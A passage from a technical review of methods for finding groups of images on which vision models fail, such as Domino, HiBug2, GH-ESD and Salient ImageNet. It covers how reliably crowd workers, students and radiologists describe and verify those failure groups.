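Domino's ten top-ranked examples were clearly better on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and the other two differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. HiBug2's groups were usually purer, perhaps because every member must have the same tags.

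Domino scored 1.00 on Waterbirds in the FACTS paper and 0.53 here. The two evaluations used different classifiers and settings, including different ways of choosing the number of groups. The 0.47 difference is larger than any gap between a word-based and a clustering method in this table, so rankings assembled from several papers deserve little confidence.

### Two kinds of diversity

When Zhang and colleagues switched HiBug2 from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, precision at 10 stayed at 0.63. Changing the language model also had little effect on GH-ESD, which scored 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the strongest version of NICO++, although all three models had presumably received the list of contexts.

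The models could have equal averages and still have found different slices. If GPT did well on umbrellas and Gemini on suitcases, for example, pooling their groups would help. Zhang and colleagues found no overall gain from replacing one model family with another, but they don't report a pooled score, so it's unknown whether using both would help.

Pooling GH-ESD's two sources of hypotheses helped. On the detection errors, hypotheses from general knowledge scored 0.62 alone and those from the images 0.21, while together they scored 0.73. Only 14 per cent of the patterns overlapped.

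The three scores also show how much of the weaker source was new. If the pooled score for each true slice is the higher of the two separate scores, then the average of the lower scores is

$$0.62+0.21-0.73=0.10$$

So about half of the 0.21 had already been found from general knowledge, and the other half was new. A source that does badly alone can still be worth adding if it leads to different findings. The same language model used both sources, so the gain came from giving it different material, as happened in AuditBench when a helper from the same family wrote more varied inputs.

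The choice of vision-language model mattered more than the choice of language model. Matching with SigLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP, reduced the score on NICO++ from 0.69 to 0.51. GPT-4o scored 0.71 but took five minutes per 1,000 images, while Qwen took ten seconds on one graphics card. If those times are for one hypothesis, matching 102 hypotheses to 12,100 images would take about 3.4 hours with Qwen and 103 hours with GPT-4o.

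### Failures that the benchmark excludes

Every true slice in GESD is a phrase that three experts wrote after looking at the errors, so a failure they did not notice or could not describe never became a slice. For example, if one camera had a faulty sensor, the errors it caused would have disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the remaining predictions with correct answers, except for those that happened to fit another slice. A clustering method could not have found that failure because it was no longer in the data.

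This was a reasonable way to build a benchmark, since a method can't get a fair score for finding a pattern that nobody has labelled. But as a result, GESD, like dcbench, can't measure how many failures a language-first audit misses because they are hard to describe in words.

Some failures had no matching hypothesis even though they could be described in words. GH-ESD averaged 0.81 on the 21 segmentation slices but scored zero on "surfboard on land". That phrase is as ordinary as "closed umbrella", and the language model had been told to consider backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *GH-ESD* that "automatically generated hypotheses may not guarantee completeness". They suggest combining automated discovery with human reasoning, and have built a tool that lets people guide the search and choose which hypotheses to test.

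Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about tagging mistakes, arguing that a few wrong tags will hardly change a slice's average performance. That is true if the mistakes are scattered, but if the model tags every tinted photograph as having normal colour, they don't average out, and no combination of tags will isolate the faulty camera's photographs.

A fairer test would include failures that have no everyday name. Researchers could plant some, for instance by training a detector on images where a faint colour cast or a trace of file compression accompanies one kind of object. They would then know which images belonged to each planted slice without 1,500 hours of annotation. They should keep the detector's natural errors in the data, because a method used in a real audit has to separate the pattern from other errors.

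All the methods would need to audit the same detector, receive the same information about the data and return the same number of groups. The clustering method should suit the task. MCSD, for example, has already found groups of errors in object detection. A precise group is of little use if nobody can tell what its members share, so people who don't know what the researchers planted would have to inspect the groups and try to work it out.

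## Fifteen people asked to describe groups of errors

People can describe a group of errors confidently and still be wrong about where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this happens. They showed people groups of photographs without labels or captions, asked what kind of photograph the model had trouble with, and checked the answers. The researchers had not planted any of the model's failures.

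The target model was a small image classifier that identifies objects in everyday photographs. Johnson and colleagues used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. An error was a failure to detect an object that was in the picture. For each kind of object, they took the top four groups from each of two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which use the model's errors to help cluster images. They also made four sets of randomly chosen errors for each kind. This gave 40 groups from the algorithms and 20 random sets.

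The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each described 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing the sources, which gave 180 descriptions in all. Three students saw each group. Before starting on an object, a student saw 40 random photographs of it and the model's overall accuracy. For each group, the student then saw the 20 highest-ranked photographs, with red borders around the errors. The student wrote a failure hypothesis, selected the photographs that matched it, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

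Johnson and colleagues tested each hypothesis on a new sample from the same collection of photographs:

1. CLIP ranks all the photographs of the object by how well they fit the description.
2. A person looks through up to 80 of the highest-ranked photographs and keeps the first 40 that really match.
3. The model's accuracy on these photographs, $A_{\text{match}}$, is compared with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best fit a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli", $A_{\text{object}}$.

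A hypothesis counted as correct if

$$A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{match}} > 0.20$$

so the model had to be at least 20 percentage points less accurate on the photographs described.

### How often the descriptions were right

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |

Domino's groups led to correct hypotheses about twice as often as random errors did, the only statistically significant difference. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot could both be chance. Varying the 20-point threshold between 10 and 40 points didn't change how the three ranked.

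The random sets did fairly well, even though producing them takes no algorithm. If the model often fails on a type of photograph, that type will be common among its errors, so a person may notice it even in an unsorted sample. The 35 per cent is therefore the baseline for judging clustering.

The percentages are imprecise because, with 15 to 40 matching photographs, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 50 per cent is 8 to 13 points. Some hypotheses therefore probably fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The significance tests also treat the hypotheses as independent, although each student wrote 12 of them and each group produced three.

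### Coherent groups that mislead

A coherent group of photographs does not necessarily reveal a weakness in the model, although coherence is often taken as a sign that a slice-discovery method works. Even if 18 of 20 photographs show broccoli on a pizza, the model may not have trouble with broccoli on pizzas. Among the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between how many photographs matched a student's hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent overall.

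The city's bicycle detector illustrates this. It finds 92.5 per cent of the bicycles in 1,000 photographs. Suppose 400 of the untinted photographs show someone riding the bicycle. The detector misses 5 per cent of these, or 20. One algorithm returns those 20 misses as a group, and another returns 20 of the 30 misses with a green tint.

| | Riders | Green tint |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the group | 20 | 20 |
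| Photographs that match the description | 20 | 20 |
| Detector's accuracy on the group | 0% | 0% |
| All such photographs in the collection | 400 | 100 |
| Detector's accuracy on all of them | 95% | 70% |

Both groups are perfectly coherent, and the detector fails on every photograph in them. The first hypothesis is false, however, because the detector does slightly better than average on bicycles with riders. The second is true, and its gap of 22.5 points would pass the test used in the experiment. Someone who saw only the groups could not tell which hypothesis was true, because the algorithms left out the 380 bicycles with riders and 70 tinted bicycles that the detector handled correctly.

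In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), Gao, Ilharco and colleagues ran Domino on the errors of a strong ImageNet classifier and had software describe the groups. One description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was clear and specific, but the classifier failed on only 10 per cent of the new photographs they collected to fit it. The average failure rate across the sensible descriptions was 7 to 9 per cent, no higher than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

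The finding about coherence comes from only about 85 hypotheses, so the true correlation could be anywhere between roughly −0.15 and 0.27. Coherence did distinguish the algorithms' groups from the random sets, which were less coherent and less often described correctly. But among the groups an algorithm had selected, it did not distinguish good ones from bad ones. Domino and PlaneSpot, for example, had almost identical coherence but differed by 24 points in correctness.

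The students also found the algorithms' groups significantly easier to describe than random errors. PlaneSpot's groups were easy to describe but misled the students about half the time. An auditor may well mistake ease of description for a sign that the description is right.

### Three readers, three descriptions

If a group has one obvious theme, different people should describe it in the same way. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for 25 per cent of the 40 groups from the algorithms, and all three gave different ones for 30 per cent. For the remaining 45 per cent, two agreed and one did not. One group with full agreement showed broccoli on pizza.

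Whether two descriptions are equivalent is a matter of judgement. Two annotators compared the 120 possible pairs of descriptions, and Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. That gave 48 equivalent pairs, but the annotators agreed on only 26 of them. Counting only those 26 would have shown even less agreement among the students.

On the other hand, descriptions counted as different can overlap heavily. "A photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" counted as different because a child can sit beside broccoli without eating it. The instructions probably added to the disagreement. In a pilot study, people often gave answers with two parts, such as a silhouetted giraffe or a giraffe with a striped animal. In the main experiment, participants had to choose one theme, so two students who noticed both themes might have written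 down different ones.

Johnson and colleagues suggest using the disagreement by having a team discuss several hypotheses for each group, which pools the readers' findings instead of taking a vote. They did not test this approach, and they don't report how often at least one of the three descriptions was correct.

Pooling also means more hypotheses to check. By the counts above, the 40 groups produced 82 different hypotheses, about two per group. Many would be wrong, since 39 per cent of the testable hypotheses from these groups were.

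### Where words come back in

The groups had no text attached, but the experiment relied on words at two later points. The first was the description, which the instructions said should be clear enough for another person to quickly decide whether a new photograph belonged. "Small tennis rackets" was an example of a bad answer, because people may disagree about what counts as small. This rule is sensible if someone is going to act on the description, but it is hard to follow for a student who sees that some photographs look slightly odd and can't say why. The experiment measures whether people can name a problem correctly, which is harder than noticing it.

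The second point was the search for matching photographs, which CLIP had to find from the text. Johnson and colleagues dropped a hypothesis from the correctness results if they found fewer than 15 matches, which removed 44 of the 180 hypotheses. Nine of the 44 came from the random sets, so the check excluded 15 per cent of the hypotheses about random errors and 29 per cent of those about the algorithms' groups.

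About 52 of the 85 testable hypotheses from the algorithms' groups were correct, or 61 per cent. If the 35 untested hypotheses were included, the share could be anywhere from 43 per cent, if all of them were wrong, to about 73 per cent, if all were right. The exclusions also affect the kind of failure that a language-first audit misses, because a hypothesis is dropped if the photographs it describes are rare or if CLIP can't find them from the words. "Bicycles in photographs with a faint green cast" might well be dropped for the second reason, even though the city has 100 such photographs.

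Some ordinary descriptions are also difficult for CLIP. The instructions gave "tennis rackets without people" as a good answer, but Yuan, Walker and colleagues report in *VibE* (2025) that CLIP's trouble with negation extends to image searches. A search for rackets without people may return many rackets with people, which the human check then rejects.

Even when CLIP finds matching photographs, its ranking affects the verdict on a hypothesis, because it tends to put clear, typical views of an object first. The model detected 88 per cent of the broccoli in the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest, but only 58 per cent in the whole collection. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared one CLIP sample with another. They also tried comparing the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. A third method made the same comparison but ranked photographs by whether they fitted the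 hypothesis better than the plain name of the object. This found more matches, but the photographs tended to be harder. The table shows the percentage of hypotheses that were correct under each method.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP samples (main method) | 35 | 49 | 73 | 51 |
| Compared with all photographs | 20 | 41 | 53 | 37 |
| Compared with all, different ranking | 48 | 67 | 89 | 68 |

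The ranking is the same each time, and Domino is always significantly better than random errors. The absolute figures are much less reliable, since people were right about Domino's groups in about half to nearly nine tenths of cases, depending on the search.

### What the descriptions cost

The students reported spending 30 to 55 minutes on the task, and each received a $20 gift card. Each student described 12 groups, so a description took 2.5 to 4.6 minutes on average, including time spent on the instructions, and cost $1.67. All 180 descriptions took 7.5 to 14 hours in total and cost $300.

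Johnson and colleagues then tested the descriptions themselves, but did not time this work. Looking at up to 80 photographs for each of 180 hypotheses could mean 14,400 judgements, which would take 12 hours at three seconds each. Checking the descriptions may therefore take about as long as writing them. This estimate doesn't include writing the criteria for a match. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, someone had to decide that a person standing near a giraffe without any food did not count.

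Yuan and colleagues interviewed seven engineers at a technology company and found that they seldom tested their explanations for a model's errors before changing the model or the data. One engineer spent one to two hours hand-picking images to examine a single type of problem. If about half of the explanations are wrong, as they were for PlaneSpot's groups, a team that skips the test could easily spend much more than 12 hours collecting data it doesn't need.

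### Showing the successes as well

The groups mislead by leaving out the model's successes. As a remedy, Johnson and colleagues propose tools that look for counter-examples, meaning photographs that fit the hypothesis but that the model gets right. Several students had asked for something similar. One wanted to retrieve other photographs while writing the description, to see how good it was.

In the bicycle example, a small random sample would be enough. On average, the detector would miss one of 20 random photographs of riders and six of 20 random tinted photographs. If the city accepted a hypothesis only when the detector missed at least four of the 20, it would accept the tint hypothesis about 89 per cent of the time and the rider hypothesis about 2 per cent of the time.

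Finding the 20 photographs is the harder part. One photograph in ten has the tint, so a person would have to look through about 200 at random, which takes roughly ten minutes at three seconds each. This needs neither CLIP nor a precise description, but people are unreliable at recognising a faint tint in single photographs. Once somebody suspects the tint, measuring the average colour of each photograph would work better.

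Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, a tool that lets people test ideas as they go. A user types a description, the tool fetches photographs from a collection of five billion, and the user marks where the target model fails. The next batch includes photographs that resemble those failures. In a study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with this feedback as with a plain text search. The ImageNet classifier failed on 28 per cent of new photographs that fitted the users' descriptions, about three to four times its failure rate on photographs that fitted descriptions Domino generated automatically.

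That comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because Gao and colleagues used the five descriptions with the most failures for each object. The tool also searches for more failures, not for counter-examples, so the failure rate a user sees during a session is too high. Each search starts from words, so AdaVision is good for testing and refining a hypothesis, but users are less likely to discover the tint with it.

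### When a language model summarises the groups

Later tools show people unlabelled groups with a description written by a language model. VibE, built by Yuan and colleagues, clusters all the images by their CLIP embeddings, whether or not the target succeeded on them. A captioner describes the images and GPT-4 summarises each cluster. The screen shows the best and worst results side by side, so people see successes from the start. It also compares groups using confidence intervals.

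Six engineers tried VibE on models like those they worked with. Five of them formed hypotheses from the summaries, which suggests that a summary can easily steer what people look for. The sixth found the summaries useful but preferred to inspect the images. In two cases, inspection revealed something that the summary had left out:

- A model that reconstructs faces did worst on a cluster that the summary described as people with headscarves and glasses. An engineer looked at the pictures and saw that most showed the same woman at different events.
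- An object detector did worst on a cluster of fruit in markets. An engineer compared its answers with the labels and found that annotators had sometimes marked each banana separately and sometimes marked a whole pile, so the labels were partly to blame.

In the first case the summary was still useful. When the engineer searched for other people with hats, headscarves or glasses, the model did significantly worse on them too.

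Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, had six experts in driver assistance try a similar tool for object detectors. VISLIX groups a detector's errors by image embeddings of the object and its surroundings. A vision-language model then answers questions about each error, and GPT-3.5 combines the answers into an explanation for the group. The experts had a ten-minute tutorial and 30 minutes to explore. They also rated explanations for detectors they had not explored. They agreed with 65 per cent, disagreed with 14 per cent and were neutral on the rest.

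The experts' agreement does not show that an explanation is correct. They judged whether it fitted the images in front of them, and in Johnson and colleagues' experiment a good fit did not predict a correct hypothesis. Some explanations did not even fit the images. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but it had more likely found only part of a dog that was behind them.

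The experts could also test their own ideas, but the test was weak. One suspected that snow caused a car detector to fail, searched for snowy scenes, and got a recall of 0.27, against 0.78 overall. The search covered only the detector's errors, of which the expert kept eight missed cars and five false detections. VISLIX then added only successes whose embeddings were close to those errors, and the published figures imply that there were three. Cars that the detector found in other snowy photographs did not count, so the low recall may largely reflect how the group was chosen, as with the bicycles and riders.

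The tool was more convincing when an expert worked from the picture of the embeddings. He noticed, without using an explanation, a dense patch that the clustering had not marked as a group. He opened it and found images of people with horses, which the person detector often got wrong. This is a single case, and horses are easy to name, but it shows that a person can correct the clustering as well as interpret its output.

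For the person detector, computing the embeddings and finding the groups took 30 minutes, while writing explanations for individual errors took 14.6 hours on an old graphics card. An auditor could therefore look at the groups before the explanations were ready, and might be less influenced by the explanations as a result.

Yan and colleagues also retrained the person detector on training images similar to eight groups that the experts had saved. Mean average precision rose from 75.4 to between 78 and 79 per cent, while the same amount of ordinary retraining lowered it to 72.7. This suggests that the groups reflected real weaknesses in the detector. However, the detector was tested on the images in which the experts had found the groups, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

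Neither study measured how many of the experts' hypotheses were correct on new images. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this for HiBug2 either, and instead asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred for coherence, coverage, insight and ease of use. People may reasonably prefer a tool with clear groups and fluent descriptions, but those same qualities made PlaneSpot's groups easy to describe.

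## Crowd workers and doctors examining unlabelled groups

The 15 students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment had to work out for themselves what a group of photographs had in common. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, gave crowd workers an easier task on a much larger scale. The workers saw five photographs, each with a highlighted region, and decided whether the region was part of the object.

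### Groups from a separate network

The groups came from the internal features of a separate network, so they did not depend on the target model's errors. This network was an image classifier trained on images altered slightly to fool it, a method called adversarial training. The method lowers a network's accuracy somewhat but makes its features easier for people to interpret.

The layer before the output has 2,048 units, or features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Singla and Feizi scored the importance of feature $j$ for class $i$ as

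$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \bar{r}_j(i)\,w_{ij}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's average activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the class's output. They kept the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

For each pair of class and feature, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated the feature most strongly, a heatmap of each, and a version of each that amplified the pattern. They also saw the name and definition of the class, with three ordinary examples, but no label for the feature. Workers chose whether the heatmaps marked the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a reason. Five workers judged each pair, and the feature counted as spurious if at least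 three chose a separate object or the background.

Only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95 per cent approval rate could take part. Singla and Feizi rejected short, generic reasons and paid a bonus for detailed ones. An early version of the question defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing what the object was, which led workers to call a dog's limbs spurious.

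*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) report an extension to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, across 357 classes. In 15 classes, they judged all five features spurious.

### What the answers cost

Workers received $0.10 per answer and earned $8 an hour on average, so an answer took about 45 seconds. At five answers for each of 5,000 pairs, the 25,000 answers cost $2,500 before bonuses and platform fees and took about 312 hours, or roughly $4 and half an hour for each feature judged spurious. The extension's figures support this count, since 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each, which matches the 19,200 answers needed for 3,840 new pairs. The original study's figures are less clear, since 205 workers averaging 5.66 tasks would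 give about 1,160 answers instead of the 5,800 needed for its 1,160 pairs.

One practised reader could be much faster than the crowd, which spent almost 19 minutes on each class, although its answers came from five people. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues say that a suitable interface lets someone inspect a class in 30 to 40 seconds, or all 1,000 classes in 8 to 11 hours.

### Whether the workers were right

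A second crowd study checked whether the heatmaps for each pair marked the same thing across images. Singla and colleagues took the 260 training images with the highest activations, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 of them. The pair passed if enough workers agreed that all the heatmaps matched (the paper gives the pass mark as a majority in one place and four out of five in another). The pass rate was 96.5 per cent for core features, those judged part of the object, and 86.8 per cent for spurious ones, so the spurious features, which are of most interest to an audit, were nearly four times as likely to fail.

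This study shows that a heatmap usually marks the same thing across many images, but not that the workers were right about whether that thing belonged to the object. Workers disagreed about one feature for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Two said the heatmaps marked the animal, and one of them mentioned its leg and head. The other three chose the background or a separate object, and two of them named the mountain.

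Mistakes of this kind could matter a lot because most features are core. If each of five workers is right 80 per cent of the time and they err independently, their majority verdict is right 94 per cent of the time. Even then, about 267 of the 630 features judged spurious, or over 40 per cent, would actually be core. If each worker is right 90 per cent of the time, only about 38 of the 630 would be core. Both accuracy figures are assumed, and the majority would be less reliable if workers shared the same mistakes.

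### From a judged feature to a failure

A spurious feature is only a candidate until someone tests whether the target depends on it. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to the highlighted regions. A standard classifier correctly identified 95.4 per cent of drake images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

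Wang, Moayeri and colleagues objected that noise makes images unnatural and that some models tolerate it better than others. They ranked the real images in each class instead, using the score

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{r_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that workers judged spurious for the class, $r_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on image $x$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation within the class. The researchers then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images. On the lowest-ranked images, where the spurious features were weak or absent, all 89 models were less accurate, by about 10 to 30 points on average.

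The size of the gap in each class was similar across models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. This supports using one network's features to look for weaknesses in others trained on the same data. The correlation was lowest for CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet.

In 15.7 per cent of the 357 classes, however, models did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower on the highest-ranked images, which showed a lot of the car's body, probably because the models answered with a type of car. So an auditor who correctly judges that a feature is spurious still doesn't know which images the target gets wrong.

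Coverage is also limited, because workers saw only five features per class. In the original study, spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the top, so there were probably more further down. The five strongest images can also hide a bias, as O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) found in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a classifier on images of shapes in which squares tended to be on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" showed large squares with no common position. Of six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, which exposed the bias.

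This procedure would probably miss the city's green tint, because it selects only features that make "bicycle" more likely. Even if a feature did respond to the tint, its heatmap might cover the whole picture, and none of the three answers would fit. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals that have no location. Comparing the strongest images with the weakest may help. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues did this for a classifier of hair colour and noticed that skin colour differed between the two sets.

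### A radiologist looks at the errors

Medical images are a harder test for human readers because the important differences may be invisible to anyone without training. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), compared three ways to find subgroups on which a model does badly:

- **Schema completion:** an expert decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels them in the test data.
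- **Error auditing:** an expert looks through the model's errors for a pattern.
- **Algorithmic measurement:** a program clusters the images, and people examine clusters with many errors.

They used schema completion on two sets of X-rays. A model for hip fractures found 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0 per cent of subtle ones. The model missed only about 12 fractures in total, judging by these percentages. The other dataset, MURA, labels X-rays of limbs as normal or abnormal. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images with metal implants, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

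The error audit used CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed a model's mistakes on pneumothorax and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain (chest tube). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled the drains in the test set to measure the effect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. So the model ranked a patient without pneumothorax above one with it nearly four times as often when the ill patient had no drain.

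Ghosh and colleagues later tested LADDER on this shortcut, and it recovered a failure that a doctor had already found by looking at the errors.

### Where clustering failed

For the third approach, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran K-means on the model's internal representation of the images in each class, with two to five clusters. A program then picked out a pair of large clusters with very different error rates. The table shows the percentage of images in each cluster that belonged to known subgroups. The bear, forest and lamp images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of everyday things.

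| Subgroup | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drains | 17 | 84 | 80 |
| Bears among carnivores | 36 | 6 | 20 |
| Forests among outdoor scenes | 36 | 8 | 20 |
| Lamps among household objects | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| Metal implants in MURA | 29 | 26 | 11 |
| Degenerative disease in MURA | 12 | 8 | 43 |

The drains separated so clearly that someone comparing the two clusters would almost certainly notice the difference. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease was the model's weakest subgroup but was rare in both clusters, so someone inspecting them would have had little chance of noticing it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also knew the subgroups beforehand and did not test whether a doctor could identify them from the clusters alone.

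The difference probably arose because the model relied on drains and so had to represent them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a general problem with clustering internal representations. Training teaches networks to ignore variation that doesn't matter for the task, so small differences in how a hospital acquired its images may not form clusters even when they reduce accuracy.

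Searching file records, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest, may not reveal all the causes that captions omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which introduces a method for finding medical subgroups when records are incomplete, notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have.

Once a doctor has identified a subgroup, developers can label it and train on it. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, tested a commercial model trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 chest X-ray studies, its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not perform meaningfully worse when there was no drain. Its performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that was not among the 124 findings. That fits the idea that labels help, but pneumothorax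 is also harder to see in these patients. The corresponding author works for the model's developer, and the test data came from the same population as the training data.

### What lay and expert readers can recognise

None of these studies showed the same groups to both crowd workers and doctors, so any comparison is indirect. The crowd workers could recognise a spider's legs or a mountain behind a goat, and had definitions for unfamiliar classes. They would probably have struggled to see a subtle fracture. A chest drain is easier to see, and a lay reader might well notice that the missed cases seldom contained a tube.

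Understanding why the tube matters requires medical training. A drain means that doctors have already found and treated the pneumothorax, so the patients without drains, whom the model misses most, are the ones still in danger. An auditor who ranked failures by size alone would put a less serious one first. On MURA, the AUC for degenerative disease was 0.15 below the overall figure, compared with a gap of 0.10 for patients without drains, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the larger gap unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

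Experts also overlook things. In routine work, radiologists had marked only 60 per cent of the degenerative cases in MURA as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that doctors often leave out findings that don't affect treatment, much as people leave unremarkable details out of captions. Schema completion can't find a subgroup that its designer didn't think of, and an error audit may miss a rare subgroup because the reader sees too few examples. The chest-drain audit used only one radiologist, so it doesn't show whether another doctor would have noticed the same pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say these methods require substantial effort from clinicians, but don't report how many hours the review took.

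### Replacing the readers with models

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues suggested two ways to do without crowd workers. A program could outline the object and call a feature spurious if most of its heatmap lies outside the outline. Or someone could list possible spurious features in words and use CLIP to rank the images by each. The outline method still groups images without using words, although it would not help with a tint that covers the whole image. The list method has the same weakness as a language-first audit, because it only covers features that someone has put into words.

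Later studies have compared software with human readers, mostly on easier questions. *SpurLens* (2025) uses an object detector to rank images by whether a named cue, such as a particular object, is present. On the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked images, people agreed with the detector 92.5 per cent of the time for COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and 89.4 per cent for ImageNet. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, accuracy gaps based on the detector's rankings correlated at 0.988 with gaps based on human labels. This is strong evidence that software can check for a known cue, at least in clear cases. These comparisons don't test whether software can judge that a cue is spurious or notice one that nobody has named.

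*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) criticises human labelling as expensive and subjective. It reports that removing the spurious attributes its automatic method found improved a model about as much as, or more than, removing those that people found. The method and the people could have chosen different attributes and still produced similar improvements, so the result doesn't measure whether they agree. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compare explanations of a target model's decisions with what people have specified for each class. People still decide what the target model should look at, but they no longer have to inspect every image.

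The most informative comparison with human readers comes from a different task. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies the internal features of image generators, had people and a vision-language model describe what had changed in generated pictures. In four of five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with one another. In the fifth, the model identified 53 of 114 stick-like objects as clear baseball bats, although the annotators no longer recognised them as bats. It therefore put the share of pictures in which the bat had lost its identity but kept its shape at 37.5 per cent, compared with the annotators' 87.5 per cent. A model that fills in familiar objects in this way could easily overlook what is odd about a group of errors.

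Raw agreement would also be a poor measure for the Salient ImageNet task. A model that answered "main object" every time would agree with the workers' verdict on 87.4 per cent of the 5,000 pairs without finding any spurious features. A useful comparison would have to report how many of the 630 spurious features the model found and how many core features it wrongly flagged. Even then, it would measure agreement with the workers, whose accuracy is uncertain.

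*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) reuses the workers' answers, starting with the features that a majority judged not to be part of the object. It then automatically discards any region that covers more than a quarter of the image and tests the rest on each target model separately. The size limit makes sense for finding distracting objects, but it would also remove a colour cast that covers the whole image.
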